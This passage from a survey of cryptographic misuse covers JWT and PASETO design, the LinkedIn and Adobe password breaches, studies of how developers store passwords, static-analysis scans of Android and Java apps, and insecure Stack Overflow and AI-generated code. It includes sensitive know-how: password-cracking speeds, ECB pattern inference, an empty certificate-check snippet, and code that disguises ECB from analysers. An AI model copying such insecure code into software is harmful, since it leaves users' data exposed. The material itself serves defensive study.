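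The attacker can still edit the start of a PASETO token. Alice could replace "v4.public" with "v4.local" and try to use the server's public key as the shared secret, much as she did with HMAC. PASETO prevents this by also requiring that each key work with only one version and one purpose, a rule described in Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *PASETO is an Even More Secure Alternative to the JOSE Standards*. RFC 8725 requires JWT libraries to enforce the same rule. PASETO had it from the start, but JWT libraries had to add it to interfaces that thousands of applications already used.

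Defenders of JWTs reply that the format is safe in a correctly configured library. Auth0 writes that many of the attacks concern the implementation of JWTs, not their design. Fujie and Suzuki (2026) give some support for this in *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines*. They tested a JWT-based format for digital identity documents, which the European Union has chosen for its identity wallets. Their verifier had a list of permitted algorithms and resisted both unsigned tokens and algorithm confusion. But they note that a developer can forget to configure such a list. Whether that would be the developer's fault or the designers' is part of a wider argument about misuse.

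Defenders also say that applications must be able to change algorithms, and RFC 8725 requires this. They have a good case. TLS already supported other ciphers, so the IETF could ban RC4 without replacing the whole protocol. But a server can change its algorithm without reading the choice from each token. McLean's key IDs allow this, and so do PASETO's versions. Paragon released two new versions of PASETO in 2021, one of them for users who need NIST-approved algorithms. The revision of RFC 8725 comes close to McLean's proposal. It keeps the algorithm's name in the header but requires libraries to check it against the key's algorithm.

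In *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens*, Tervoort (2023) criticizes the JWT standards but calls them a large improvement on older ones such as XML Encryption, which he considers fundamentally broken.

PASETO would be the safer choice for a developer who controls both the server that issues tokens and the one that checks them. However, Gupta's *PASETO Explained* points out that it has fewer libraries than JWT and that OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the main standards for logging in to one site with an account from another, don't use it. Its designers submitted it to the IETF, but the draft, *PASETO (Platform-Agnostic SEcurity TOkens)* (Terjesen, Haussmann and Arciszewski, 2022), expired in November 2022. Developers who want to offer login through OpenID Connect therefore have to accept JWTs.

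## Password databases protected with the wrong primitive

Many developers have chosen an algorithm that is unfit for storing passwords. LinkedIn used a hash function that was too fast, and Adobe used a cipher, which anyone with the key can reverse. In both cases, the passwords could leak without anyone breaking the primitive itself.

### What password storage requires

A website has to recognise each user's password without keeping a copy, because a thief who stole the copies could log in as anyone. The usual method has three steps:

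1. When a user signs up, the site picks a random value, called a salt, and hashes the salt and the password together.
2. It stores the salt and the hash and discards the password.
3. At each login, it hashes the stored salt with whatever the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

Someone who steals a password database can't run the hash function backward, but can hash likely passwords and look for a match. This wouldn't work against a random 128-bit key, but people choose predictable passwords, and thieves have long lists of them from earlier breaches. The hash function therefore has to be slow as well as one-way. A delay of a tenth of a second does no harm to a site that computes one hash per login, but it hinders a thief who has to compute billions.

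The salt needn't be secret, but it must be different for each user. Without salts, everyone whose password is "123456" has the same SHA-1 hash, which starts with 7C4A8D09. A thief can hash each guess once and compare the result with every account's hash, or prepare a table of hashes before stealing the database. With salts, the thief has to hash each guess again for each user.

### Why a fast hash fails

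SHA-1 was designed to be fast because programs use it to fingerprint large files. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, computes about 48 billion SHA-1 hashes a second.

The password hash bcrypt repeats a slow calculation 2^c times, where c is a "cost" that the developer sets. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a thread on the forum of the password-cracking program hashcat, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second on a newer graphics card at cost 10. maxdha had expected 294,000, a benchmark figure measured at cost 5. Raising the cost by 1 doubles the work, so guessing at cost 10 should be about 32 times slower than at cost 5.

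These speeds give the following times for a single card:

| Task | SHA-1 | bcrypt at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Try a billion common passwords against one user | 0.02 seconds | 28 hours |
| Try every password of eight lower-case letters against one user | 4 seconds | 244 days |
| Try a billion common passwords against 117 million users with different salts | 28 days | 370,000 years |

If the SHA-1 hashes had no salts, the last task would take little longer than the first. Salting slows the thief greatly, but because the hash is fast, the thief still needs only a month and one graphics card.

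Researchers have found pairs of inputs with the same SHA-1 hash, which makes SHA-1 unsafe for signatures but doesn't help anyone recover a password. SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness, but like SHA-1 it is too fast to be a good choice for storing passwords. Even bcrypt can't protect the most common passwords, because at a cost factor of 10 a thief can try the top 10,000 against a user's hash in about a second.

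An attacker doesn't need specialised equipment either. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the RTX 5090, a gaming card, outperformed two far more expensive data-centre chips.

### LinkedIn

LinkedIn stored its users' passwords as unsalted SHA-1 hashes. *The Cryptographic Implications of the LinkedIn Data Breach* (2017) dates their theft to 5 June 2012, and LinkedIn confirmed it the next day. At first the theft seemed to involve about 6.5 million passwords, which LinkedIn reset. It advised its other users to change theirs.

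In May 2016, a hacker calling himself "Peace" offered 117 million email addresses and passwords from the same breach for 5 bitcoin, then about $2,200. LinkedIn said it believed the figure, according to *LinkedIn confirms 2012 hack exposed 117M user passwords* (2016). The breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned counts 164 million addresses. Its page *LinkedIn Data Breach* says people cracked the vast majority of the passwords within days of the data's release.

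LinkedIn had broken two conditions: the hash was too fast for passwords, and identical passwords had identical hashes. Soon after the theft, the company said it would store passwords with salts. Sophos, a security company, pointed out in 2016 that this applied only to passwords set after the breach. But salting the older ones would not have protected the copies the thief already had. Only a new password would have helped those users, and for four years LinkedIn had left most of them to decide whether to change theirs.

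### Adobe

Adobe's breach became public in October 2013. Have I Been Pwned's *Adobe Data Breach* counts 153 million accounts, while an Adobe statement quoted by the security blogger Graham Cluley mentioned only the 38 million active users among them. Adobe had encrypted the passwords with Triple DES (3DES), a cipher that runs DES three times to make up for DES's short key. *Passwords, user models, and Adobe's mistake*, on azuki.vip, notes that Adobe used the same key for every account.

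Encryption was the wrong primitive because it is reversible. Anyone who obtained that one key could have read every password, including the strongest. A website never needs to decrypt a password, so it has no reason to take this risk.

Attackers could work out common passwords without the key because Adobe encrypted them with 3DES in electronic codebook (ECB) mode. In this case, ECB splits the plaintext into eight-byte blocks and encrypts each one separately without a nonce, so equal blocks give equal ciphertexts. It is therefore safe only for data whose blocks don't repeat, but many users choose the same password. Every Adobe user with the password "123456" had the ciphertext 110edf2294fb8bf4. This was the most common ciphertext in the file, and "123456" is usually among the most common passwords in a breach, so attackers could match the two, which exposed about two million accounts.

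Adobe also stored users' password hints unencrypted. If three accounts share a ciphertext and their hints are "same as work", blank, and "pwd is 123456", the third hint reveals the password for all three. The file did contain hints like the third, and writing a careful hint, or none, did not protect a user from someone else's.

ECB also leaks parts of passwords. The word "password" fills exactly one block, so "password1" and "password2" have ciphertexts that start with the same block. The length of a ciphertext shows only how many blocks the password fills, so bit-tech's *Adobe data breach far worse than first claimed* goes too far when it says that attackers could work out a password's exact length.

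Encrypting each password with a fresh nonce would have hidden the repeats, much as a salt does for hashes. A misuse-resistant cipher with a constant nonce would still have revealed them. In either case, anyone who stole the key could have read the passwords.

### Experiments with developers

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested whether developers store passwords safely when nobody tells them to. They gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration code for a university social network in Java. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and the other half only that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used the Spring framework, which has a ready-made function for storing passwords, and the others used JSF, which doesn't have one.

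All ten students who had received no instruction about security stored the passwords in plain text. Of the ten who had received instruction, three also used plain text, one of them citing laziness, and seven hashed the passwords. Only four of those who hashed them scored at least six points out of seven, the researchers' threshold for good industry practice.

Three of the four good solutions used Spring's function. The five Spring users who hadn't been told about security all stored passwords in plain text. The function didn't help them because developers have to choose to call it. Interviews showed that all five understood hashing well, so ignorance of it doesn't explain why they didn't use it.

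The group then repeated the experiment with more people. The table counts anyone who used a hash function at all, even a fast one without a salt:

| Participants | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students (2017) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 students, including 18 of the first 20 (2018) | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real (2019) | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
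| Freelancers who knew it was a study (2020) | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) reports that 16 of the 40 students tried to store passwords securely. Fourteen of them had been told about security. The other two had not, and both gave up.

Most of the first study's uninstructed students said that the task hadn't asked for security. One realised that something was missing only at the final questionnaire. Others mistakenly thought that secure storage meant requiring longer passwords or using an encrypted connection, which protects a password only on its way to the server. Several assumed that a real company would have a supervisor or security expert to handle security.

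Many students also said they would have taken more care for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019) tested this by posing as a start-up with a photo-sharing site and hiring 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each. (The table leaves out one who suspected a study.) Only four of the 21 freelancers in the uninstructed group hashed the passwords in their first submission, so the lack of a real employer doesn't seem to explain much of the students' lack of care.

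When a freelancer delivered passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. After these requests, 29 of the 43 freelancers had used a hash function, but only 11 scored six points. Many of the rest used unsalted MD5, which is even faster than SHA-1, including one who called the request "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes.

Six freelancers made Adobe's mistake of encrypting the passwords reversibly, and almost all of them based the key on the website's name. Another eight used Base64, and one of them told the researchers, "It is very tough to decrypt." Base64 is an encoding that turns "password" into cGFzc3dvcmQ=, and anyone can reverse it.

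Several freelancers said the client should have listed security as a requirement, including some whose instructions did list it. One asked for another €20 to add security. Paying freelancers the higher fee had no statistically significant effect on security, though the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) told a new group of freelancers that they were taking part in a study. The results were similar, which suggests that the earlier participants weren't careless merely because they knew the passwords were fake.

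The dissertation *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that 36 developers employed by companies submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either the students or the freelancers. Explicitly asking for security still made a significant difference. These developers knew they were in a study, according to *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022), so they may have been more careful than usual.

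Another study, *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), examined why developers stored passwords the way they did. It found that they stored them insecurely but thought they were following best practice.

### Current recommendations

New systems should generally use Argon2id, which won a public competition for password hashes in 2015. It is the first choice of OWASP, a web security non-profit, according to the reference page *Argon2id*. NIST requires a salt and a suitable password hash but doesn't insist on a particular hash.

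| Function | Recommended setting | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Argon2id, first option in RFC 9106 | 2 gibibytes of memory, 1 pass, 4 parallel lanes | Servers with plenty of memory |
| Argon2id, second option in RFC 9106 | 64 mebibytes, 3 passes, 4 lanes | Servers with less memory |
| Argon2id, one of OWASP's minimum settings | 19 mebibytes, 2 passes, 1 lane | Busy login servers |
| bcrypt | Cost 12 or higher | Systems already built around bcrypt |
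| PBKDF2 with HMAC-SHA-256 | 600,000 repetitions | Systems that must comply with FIPS 140 |

RFC 9106, which specifies Argon2, recommends two sets of parameters, both with a 128-bit salt. *Choosing Parameters*, in the documentation of the Python library argon2-cffi, explains how to load either set by name, so developers don't have to copy the numbers.

Argon2id is designed to use a lot of memory. A graphics card has thousands of small processors that can make guesses at the same time, but they share the card's memory. The RTX 5090 has about 32 gigabytes, according to a hashcat benchmark log. That is enough for only about 500 guesses at a time if each uses 64 mebibytes, or about 15 if each uses 2 gibibytes. The website needs the same amount of memory to check each login, so busy servers use a lower setting.

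These settings have to rise as hardware improves. Naiakshina and colleagues noted in 2017 that NIST had once recommended at least 1,000 repetitions for PBKDF2 and was by then suggesting 10,000. The recommended number is now 600,000. None of the four good solutions in their first study would meet today's recommendations, since three used bcrypt at cost 10 and the fourth used PBKDF2 with 20,000 repetitions.

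A site can upgrade a user's hash at the next login, when it briefly has the password. It can protect inactive accounts sooner, without knowing their passwords, by feeding each old hash into Argon2id with a new salt, storing the result and deleting the old hash. At login it then applies the old hash function and then Argon2id to the password. LinkedIn could have used bcrypt in the same way to protect its old SHA-1 hashes against a second theft.

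## How common misuse is in Android and Java applications

Researchers have automatically scanned thousands of finished programs to find out how often they misuse cryptography. The best-known result is that 88% of Android apps that use cryptography break at least one rule for using it correctly, though many such violations turn out to be harmless.

### Tracing a constant key

A static analyser looks for errors in a program without running it. Suppose an app contains these three lines of slightly simplified Java:

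```
1  s = "0123456789abcdef"
2  b = s.getBytes()
3  k = new SecretKeySpec(b, "AES")
```

Line 3 makes an AES key from b. Anyone who has a copy of the app can read the text in line 1, so the key isn't secret. Searching the code for "SecretKeySpec" would find line 3 but wouldn't show where b came from. The analyser therefore starts at line 3 and works backward, keeping a list of values whose origin it doesn't yet know:

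| Line | What the line does | Values still to trace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Makes a key from b | b |
| 2 | Computes b from s | s |
| 1 | Sets s to a fixed text | None |

The list is now empty and everything that was on it came from a constant, so the analyser reports a constant key. If line 1 had fetched random data instead, the analyser would report nothing. If s were an input to the function containing these lines, the analyser would continue the trace at every call to that function in the app. This method, called backward slicing, works equally well for a salt, an IV or the name of an algorithm.

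### The 88% figure

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, built an analyser called CryptoLint. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's store between May and July 2012 and excluded those that used no cryptography or used it only through 11 common libraries, which left 15,134. CryptoLint successfully analysed 11,748 of these and ran out of time or memory on nearly all the others.

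CryptoLint checked six rules. One concerns CBC, a way of encrypting long messages that XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender XORs it with an IV, which must be random. If the IV is constant, messages that start alike have ciphertexts that start alike. Two other rules concern deriving a key from a password, which requires a salt and many repetitions of a hash function, much like storing a password.

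| Rule | Apps that broke it | Share of the 11,748 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encrypt in ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Don't use a constant key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Don't use a constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Use at least 1,000 repetitions to derive a key from a password | 1,636 | 14% |
| Don't start the secure random number generator from a constant | 1,629 | 14% |
| Don't use a constant salt to derive a key from a password | 1,574 | 13% |

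In total, 10,327 apps broke at least one rule. They make up 88% of the apps that CryptoLint analysed, but only 7% of those that Egele and colleagues downloaded.

Most of the ECB cases came from an unsafe default. In 5,656 of the 7,656 apps that used ECB, the developer had asked for a cipher such as "AES" without naming a mode, and Android used ECB. Its documentation didn't mention this default.

Some of the misuse was exploitable in practice. A game with at least 50 million installations encrypted its traffic using DES in ECB mode with a constant key, and Egele and colleagues decrypted the traffic with the key CryptoLint had found. A bookmark manager with over a million installations encrypted users' Google passwords in the same way.

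CryptoLint also missed some misuse, because it could detect a constant IV but not one that changed predictably. Egele and colleagues followed one password manager through two years of updates. It first used ECB, then CBC with a constant IV. The last version, which CryptoLint would not have flagged, generated a new IV each time, but with Android's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

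### Whose code broke the rules

Some violations occurred together. Of the 1,629 apps that seeded the random number generator with a constant, 1,588 also used ECB and broke no other rule. This pattern suggests that many developers were using the same code.

In *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications*, Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov (2018) set out to separate developers' own code from third-party libraries. Their analyser, BinSight, checks CryptoLint's six rules and uses package names to trace each violation to its source. They ran it on 10,222 of the apps from 2012 and on 95,775 apps that used cryptography, drawn from a random sample taken in May 2016.

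| Measure | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that broke a rule, as a share of apps using cryptography | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Apps that broke a rule in their own code, as a share of the same apps | 21% | 5% |
| Cryptographic calls made by libraries, as a share of all such calls | 79.5% | 90.7% |
| Calls that broke a rule, as a share of calls in apps' own code | 31.8% | 27.7% |

BinSight's figure for 2012 is higher than CryptoLint's 88%, although the apps are nearly the same. Muslukhov and colleagues attribute the difference to duplicates they had removed and files that had gone missing. That could be the whole explanation only if over half of the dropped apps broke no rule, so BinSight probably also flags more than CryptoLint did.

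By 2016, libraries were the only source of violations in 89.5% of the flagged apps. CryptoLint's list of 11 libraries was far too short, since BinSight found another 249 in the 2012 apps alone.

The trend differed greatly between rules. The percentages below seem to be shares of the apps that used the feature in question, not of all apps that used cryptography, because CryptoLint's 13% for constant salts becomes 81% here:

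| Violation | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 77% | 30% |
| Constant IV in CBC mode | 32% | 96% |
| Constant key | 70% | 93% |
| Constant salt | 81% | 74% |
| Fewer than 1,000 repetitions | 58% | 51% |
| Constant start for the random number generator | 73% | 67% |

Google's programming tool Android Studio began warning developers about the ECB default after CryptoLint's results came out. These warnings may have contributed to the improvement in the first row.

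Part of the rise in constant keys and IVs has a harmless explanation. A Google library for in-app purchases and logins, absent from the 2012 sample, contained a few encrypted texts and a small encrypted program, along with the constant key to decrypt them. Google used encryption to make the library harder for outsiders to study, not to protect anyone's data. Muslukhov and colleagues call such a case a "functional" false positive.

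That library was the only reason BinSight flagged 50,015 apps, or 56% of all those it flagged in 2016. Without it, about 40% of apps would have had a violation, instead of 92.4%.

One example from the CryptoLint study also looks less serious on closer inspection. Egele and colleagues criticised Google's advertising library for encrypting a phone's location with a constant key before sending it. Muslukhov and colleagues found that the library sent the data over HTTPS, so an eavesdropper who knew the key would still have had to break TLS.

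### Watching apps run

A static analyser can flag code that never runs. In *CRYLOGGER*, Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues avoided this by running the apps they tested, which were 1,780 of the most popular Android apps from September and October 2019. They modified Android's cryptographic library to record the values each app passed to it, then tapped and typed at random in the app and checked the record against 26 rules.

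Of these apps, 99.1% used a broken hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1, 46% used a constant key, and 12% encrypted more than one block in ECB mode. The hash figure is a poor guide to security, because programs often use these functions for harmless purposes such as recognising a file they have already processed. A more worrying finding was that about 30% of the apps encrypted local data with the same sequence of keys and IVs, which came from a single advertising library. The library's developers confirmed this but said they were not trying to prevent the attacks it allows.

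To see how many violations mattered, Piccolboni and colleagues reverse-engineered 28 apps by hand, spending about six hours on each. They judged 14 vulnerable. One was a password manager with over 50 million downloads, which generated its encryption keys from a constant starting value, so an attacker could easily work them out. Half of the 28 were popular apps chosen because they had the most violations, and the other half were chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that half of all apps are vulnerable.

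Piccolboni and colleagues contacted 306 developers and received useful replies from ten. Several replied that the badly encrypted data stayed on the phone, where an attacker would first have to get around Android's own protections. This is a reasonable argument that the problem is less urgent, but the encryption then adds almost nothing, because an attacker who gets around those protections can read the data.

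The CRYLOGGER paper also compares its tool with CryptoGuard, a static analyser designed to raise few false alarms. Under one rule on certificate checks, 57% of the apps that CryptoGuard flagged were false alarms, many of them caused by test code that developers never meant to run. But the random tapping used to run the apps for CRYLOGGER reached only about a quarter of each app's own code.

The two tools therefore gave quite different results. Among 150 apps, CRYLOGGER found 16 using ECB that CryptoGuard missed, CryptoGuard flagged 13 that CRYLOGGER did not, and both identified another four. In a separate test on 198 small programs, CryptoGuard caught 150 of the 157 that contained misuse but also flagged 24 of the 41 correct ones. CRYLOGGER caught 138 and raised no false alarms.

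### Java projects on GitHub

Rahaman and colleagues had also run their tool, CryptoGuard, on 46 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) later looked more closely at whether reports of this kind deserve attention. It analysed 936 open-source Java projects run mainly by companies. Only 210 used cryptography, and 185 of those (88.1%, or 20% of all 936 projects) had at least one misuse. The match with CryptoLint's 88% is a coincidence, since the two studies used different rules on different kinds of software.

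Wickert and colleagues used an analyser with rules written in CrySL, a language in which experts describe how to use a cryptographic library correctly. The analyser reports any departure from these rules, whereas CryptoLint and CryptoGuard look for particular known mistakes. CrySL rules can therefore catch omissions, such as a program that prepares to sign data but never calls the function that produces the signature.

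An error in an analyser's rules makes correct code look wrong. In one rule, OAEP, a secure way of preparing data for RSA encryption, was misspelled as OEAP, so the analyser flagged code with the correct spelling.

The analyser produced 2,695 reports, and the researchers checked a random sample of 157 by hand. They couldn't make sense of 31, and judged 93 of the rest correct and 35 wrong. Those last two figures add up to 128, two more than the 126 reports they say they judged, but with either total about three quarters were correct.

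Many of the correct reports still gave developers no good reason to change anything:

- Nine concerned code with no security purpose. A machine-learning library, for example, used MD5 to check that a list of numbers hadn't changed during a calculation.
- In 22, the program kept a password or other secret as ordinary Java text, which it can't reliably erase from memory. An attacker would need access to that memory, and some libraries supply passwords only in this form.
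- Thirteen were deliberate, such as examples of misuse in the test files of a program that detects misuse.
- Eight depended on whether a certain loop ever ran zero times, which was usually harmless.

Even if none of these groups overlap, 41 reports remain, or 26% of the sample, so at least a quarter of them seem to have been both correct and worth acting on.

Wickert and colleagues rated 43% of all 2,695 reports as high severity. The rating is based on the type of mistake, such as a predictable key, and doesn't show that anyone could exploit the particular case. They reported 55 confirmed misuses to the projects and heard back about 22. Maintainers fixed one and dismissed 15, for instance because the code only generated test data or never reached customers.

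### Misuse that analysers overlook

False alarms inflate the headline figures, but analysers also miss real misuse. *From base cases to backdoors* (Olaiya and Nadkarni, 2025) collected 140,431 cryptographic calls from 20,508 Android apps, mostly companion apps for smart-home devices and similar products. Only about half of the calls that chose a cipher named it in a literal string such as "AES/GCM/NoPadding". The others took the name from another part of the program or assembled it from pieces.

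Some code seemed designed to mislead. In one pattern, which occurred 858 times, the code contained the safe name "AES/GCM/NoPadding" but changed GCM to ECB before using it, by moving the G back two places in the alphabet and the M back 11. A reviewer who searched the code would find only GCM.

Olaiya and Nadkarni think some developers wanted to evade analysers and reviewers. That is possible, but the code doesn't show why they wrote it that way, and a shared library could account for many of the 858 cases.

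They then tested six popular analysers on 23 of the simplest patterns they had found in apps. For 12 patterns, none of the analysers could determine what the code did. At least one analyser fully detected the misuse in five others, and the remaining six patterns produced only partial or misdirected warnings. Earlier research had shown that some analysers recognised "DES" but missed "des", which Java treats as the same cipher.

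Of 21,682 custom functions for checking a server's certificate, 7,417 (34%) were empty and so accepted any certificate. This is a share of custom functions, not of apps.

### Reported vulnerabilities

Public vulnerability databases avoid most false alarms, because somebody has usually examined each flaw before it gets an entry. Lazar and colleagues studied 269 cases of cryptographic flaws and traced most of them to applications and only seven to the primitives themselves.

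The count of reported flaws shows where those flaws lie but not how common misuse is. It includes 25 applications with keys written into the code, reported over more than three years. CryptoLint found 3,644 Android apps with constant keys in one 2012 sample. Even if most of those were harmless, many flaws must be missing from the database.

There is much more application code than library code, so the count doesn't mean that application developers are more careless than library developers. PortSwigger's *'Complexity is an even worse enemy of security in cryptographic software'* reports research that found more vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries than in a comparable amount of other code.

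More recent data are consistent with Lazar's. In a July 2026 post, Semgrep ranked the cryptographic flaws in GitHub's database of security advisories. The two largest groups were faulty signature checks and the use of broken or risky algorithms, while failures of the primitives themselves were a minority. The post doesn't give the numbers in its text. Semgrep also describes mistakes from old advisories reappearing in new libraries and other programming languages.

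### Go, and whether rates have fallen

Wickert and colleagues cite earlier studies of iPhone apps, Python projects and the built-in software of connected devices, which found misuse rates from nearly 25% to 82%. It is unclear how much of this range comes from differences in the software and how much from differences in the analysers.

One comparison suggests that the choice of analyser matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, Andersson and Monperrus (2026) ran four analysers on the same 328 open-source projects, all of which depended on cryptography for their main purpose. The projects were written in Go, a language widely used for server software such as Kubernetes.

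| Analyser | Share of the 328 projects flagged | Reports of insecure random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 28.4% | 14 |
| Gopher | 50.0% | 0 |
| Gosec | 84.5% | 2,517 |
| Snyk Code | 92.7% | 17 |

Misuse appears to affect a minority of Go projects when measured with CodeQL alone, but nearly all of them when measured with Snyk Code alone. Gosec reports every use of Go's ordinary random number generator, even in code unrelated to security, while CodeQL reports a use only if it can trace the number to a cryptographic function.

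Together the four analysers flagged 6,152 lines of code, but all four agreed on only 1.3% of them. Some of the disagreement is expected, because Snyk Code checks for only four of the 14 kinds of misuse in the study and Gopher checks for 13. Andersson and Monperrus examined five of the TLS warnings that all four analysers gave, and all five were correct.

Language models might eventually detect misuse better than static analysers, because they can take into account what code is for. In 2024 studies that Andersson and Monperrus summarise, models found more kinds of misuse than the analysers did but raised more false alarms. Models have improved greatly since then. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a nonce flaw in wolfSSL of a kind that none of CryptoLint's six rules covers.

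The evidence that misuse has become rarer is strongest for ECB. BinSight measured a large fall between 2012 and 2016 using the same tool and rules for both years. CRYLOGGER's figure of 12% for popular apps in 2019 fits this trend, although it came from a different method. BinSight also found a slight improvement in developers' own code.

The newer studies can't show whether misuse as a whole has become more or less common. They use different rules and software, and neither the 2025 study of Android apps nor the 2026 study of Go repeats an earlier measurement. A convincing answer would require running an old analyser on new apps, then checking by hand how many of its reports describe something an attacker could exploit.

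## Insecure code from developer forums and AI assistants

Developers often take cryptographic code from libraries or from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions with short pieces of code called snippets. AI assistants learned to program partly from public code like this and repeat many of its mistakes.

### From Stack Overflow into apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected Stack Overflow's Android questions and answers up to March 2016 and found 3,834 different snippets that used security functions. They rated by hand the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, then trained a classifier on these ratings to sort the rest. Together, the two methods labelled 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure.

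They then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for matching code. Of these apps, 200,672 (15.4%) contained at least one of the security snippets, and 97.9% of those contained an insecure one.

A single snippet accounts for most of this result. It appeared in 180,388 apps and replaces Android's standard certificate check with a function that does nothing:

```
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
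```

In Java, this function is supposed to raise an error if the certificate is bad. An empty function never raises one, so the app accepts every certificate. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the apps' code came from Stack Overflow, since people may have copied it from a third site into both the apps and Stack Overflow. The empty check is also so short that many developers could have written it independently. Far more apps matched code in questions (198,347) than code in answers (40,786), which may mean people were asking about code already in circulation.

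The danger varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random number generation | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 14 | 4,012 |

Developers who post hashing code can go wrong mainly in their choice of function, while those who post encryption code must also choose a mode, a key and an IV. Of the 189 answers that encrypted with a shared key, 159 were insecure. Some used a fixed string such as "ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey" as the key.

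In comments, readers warned against insecure snippets, including the empty certificate check, but developers still copied them. Apps contained snippets with warnings more often than snippets without them. Insecure answers with a warning also had a higher average score from readers, 15.5 compared with 6.2 for those without. This is probably because popular posts attract more copying and more comments of every kind, rather than because warnings make code more attractive.

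### Comparing sources of help

*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) tested whether developers do better with some sources than with others, which a search of finished apps can't show. The experiment involved 54 people with Android programming experience, most of them students. Each person had four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each, and could use only the sources the researchers assigned. The instructions didn't mention security.

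In one task, an app had to connect to a server whose certificate carried a slightly different name. A participant could solve this securely by accepting that one certificate, or insecurely by accepting all of them. The other tasks concerned password storage, communication between apps and unnecessary permissions, so the experiment covers Android security in general. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give these results in a later article:

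| Permitted source | Tasks completed | Secure share of completed tasks | Secure share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Android documentation | 21 of 52 (40%) | 86% | 35% |
| Two books | 37 of 56 (66%) | 73% | 48% |
| Any website, plus the books | 29 of 56 (52%) | 66% | 34% |
| Stack Overflow | 35 of 52 (67%) | 51% | 35% |

Stack Overflow users completed many more tasks than readers of the official documentation, but a much smaller share of their solutions were secure. Both groups produced 18 secure solutions. Stack Overflow users also produced 17 insecure ones, while documentation readers produced three and more often failed to finish. An unfinished task harms nobody in an experiment, but a developer with a deadline has to finish it. Participants who used books did best overall, though few developers would turn to a book first.

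Participants who could use any source spent more time on the official documentation than on Stack Overflow, but they often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. The 14 professional programmers completed slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

### Warnings at the moment of copying

Stack Overflow also has plenty of secure code. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography* (2019), Fischer, Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise insecure snippets, and found a secure alternative with the same purpose for 99.4% of them. They then built a modified version of the site that marked insecure snippets, linked to safer ones, ranked posts with only secure code higher in searches, and showed a reminder when someone copied insecure code.

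In a test with 27 people, mostly students, 16 used the modified site and 11 used an ordinary version. With the modified site, 85% of solutions created an encryption key securely, compared with 40% in the other group. For a check that accepts only one particular server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small groups.

The changes helped less with two other tasks. Only 46% of solutions from the modified site created an IV securely, and 38% chose a secure version of TLS. Neither result was significantly better than the other group's. Every insecure TLS solution came from a snippet that the site had clearly marked as insecure. Four of the insecure IV solutions used code that the network had wrongly recommended. In the rest, people combined two secure snippets, taking the line that sets the IV from one and an empty array from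 the other, which produced an IV of all zeros.

Both groups copied insecure snippets at about the same rate, but people using the modified site were more likely to discard them before pasting. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder was the most likely reason. Hardly anyone clicked on the recommended alternatives.

### AI assistants writing Java

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of AI-written cryptographic code. In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, they reported misuse in about 70% of the Java programs they examined from ChatGPT, including every program for some tasks.

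Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, repeated 12 of these tasks with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the older of the two. They wrote each task in three wordings and ran each wording 30 times per model with each of 11 kinds of prompt, which gave 23,760 programs. They counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the required functions. They then checked the valid programs for 13 kinds of misuse, using CryptoGuard and a review by one of the researchers.

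When the prompt contained only the task description, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's misused cryptography. Neither model made a mistake in signing data or in public-key encryption. But all of Llama's valid programs for encrypting with a shared key, deriving a key from a password or checking a certificate contained misuse. These tasks involve several choices that the prompt didn't mention, such as the salt and the number of repetitions.

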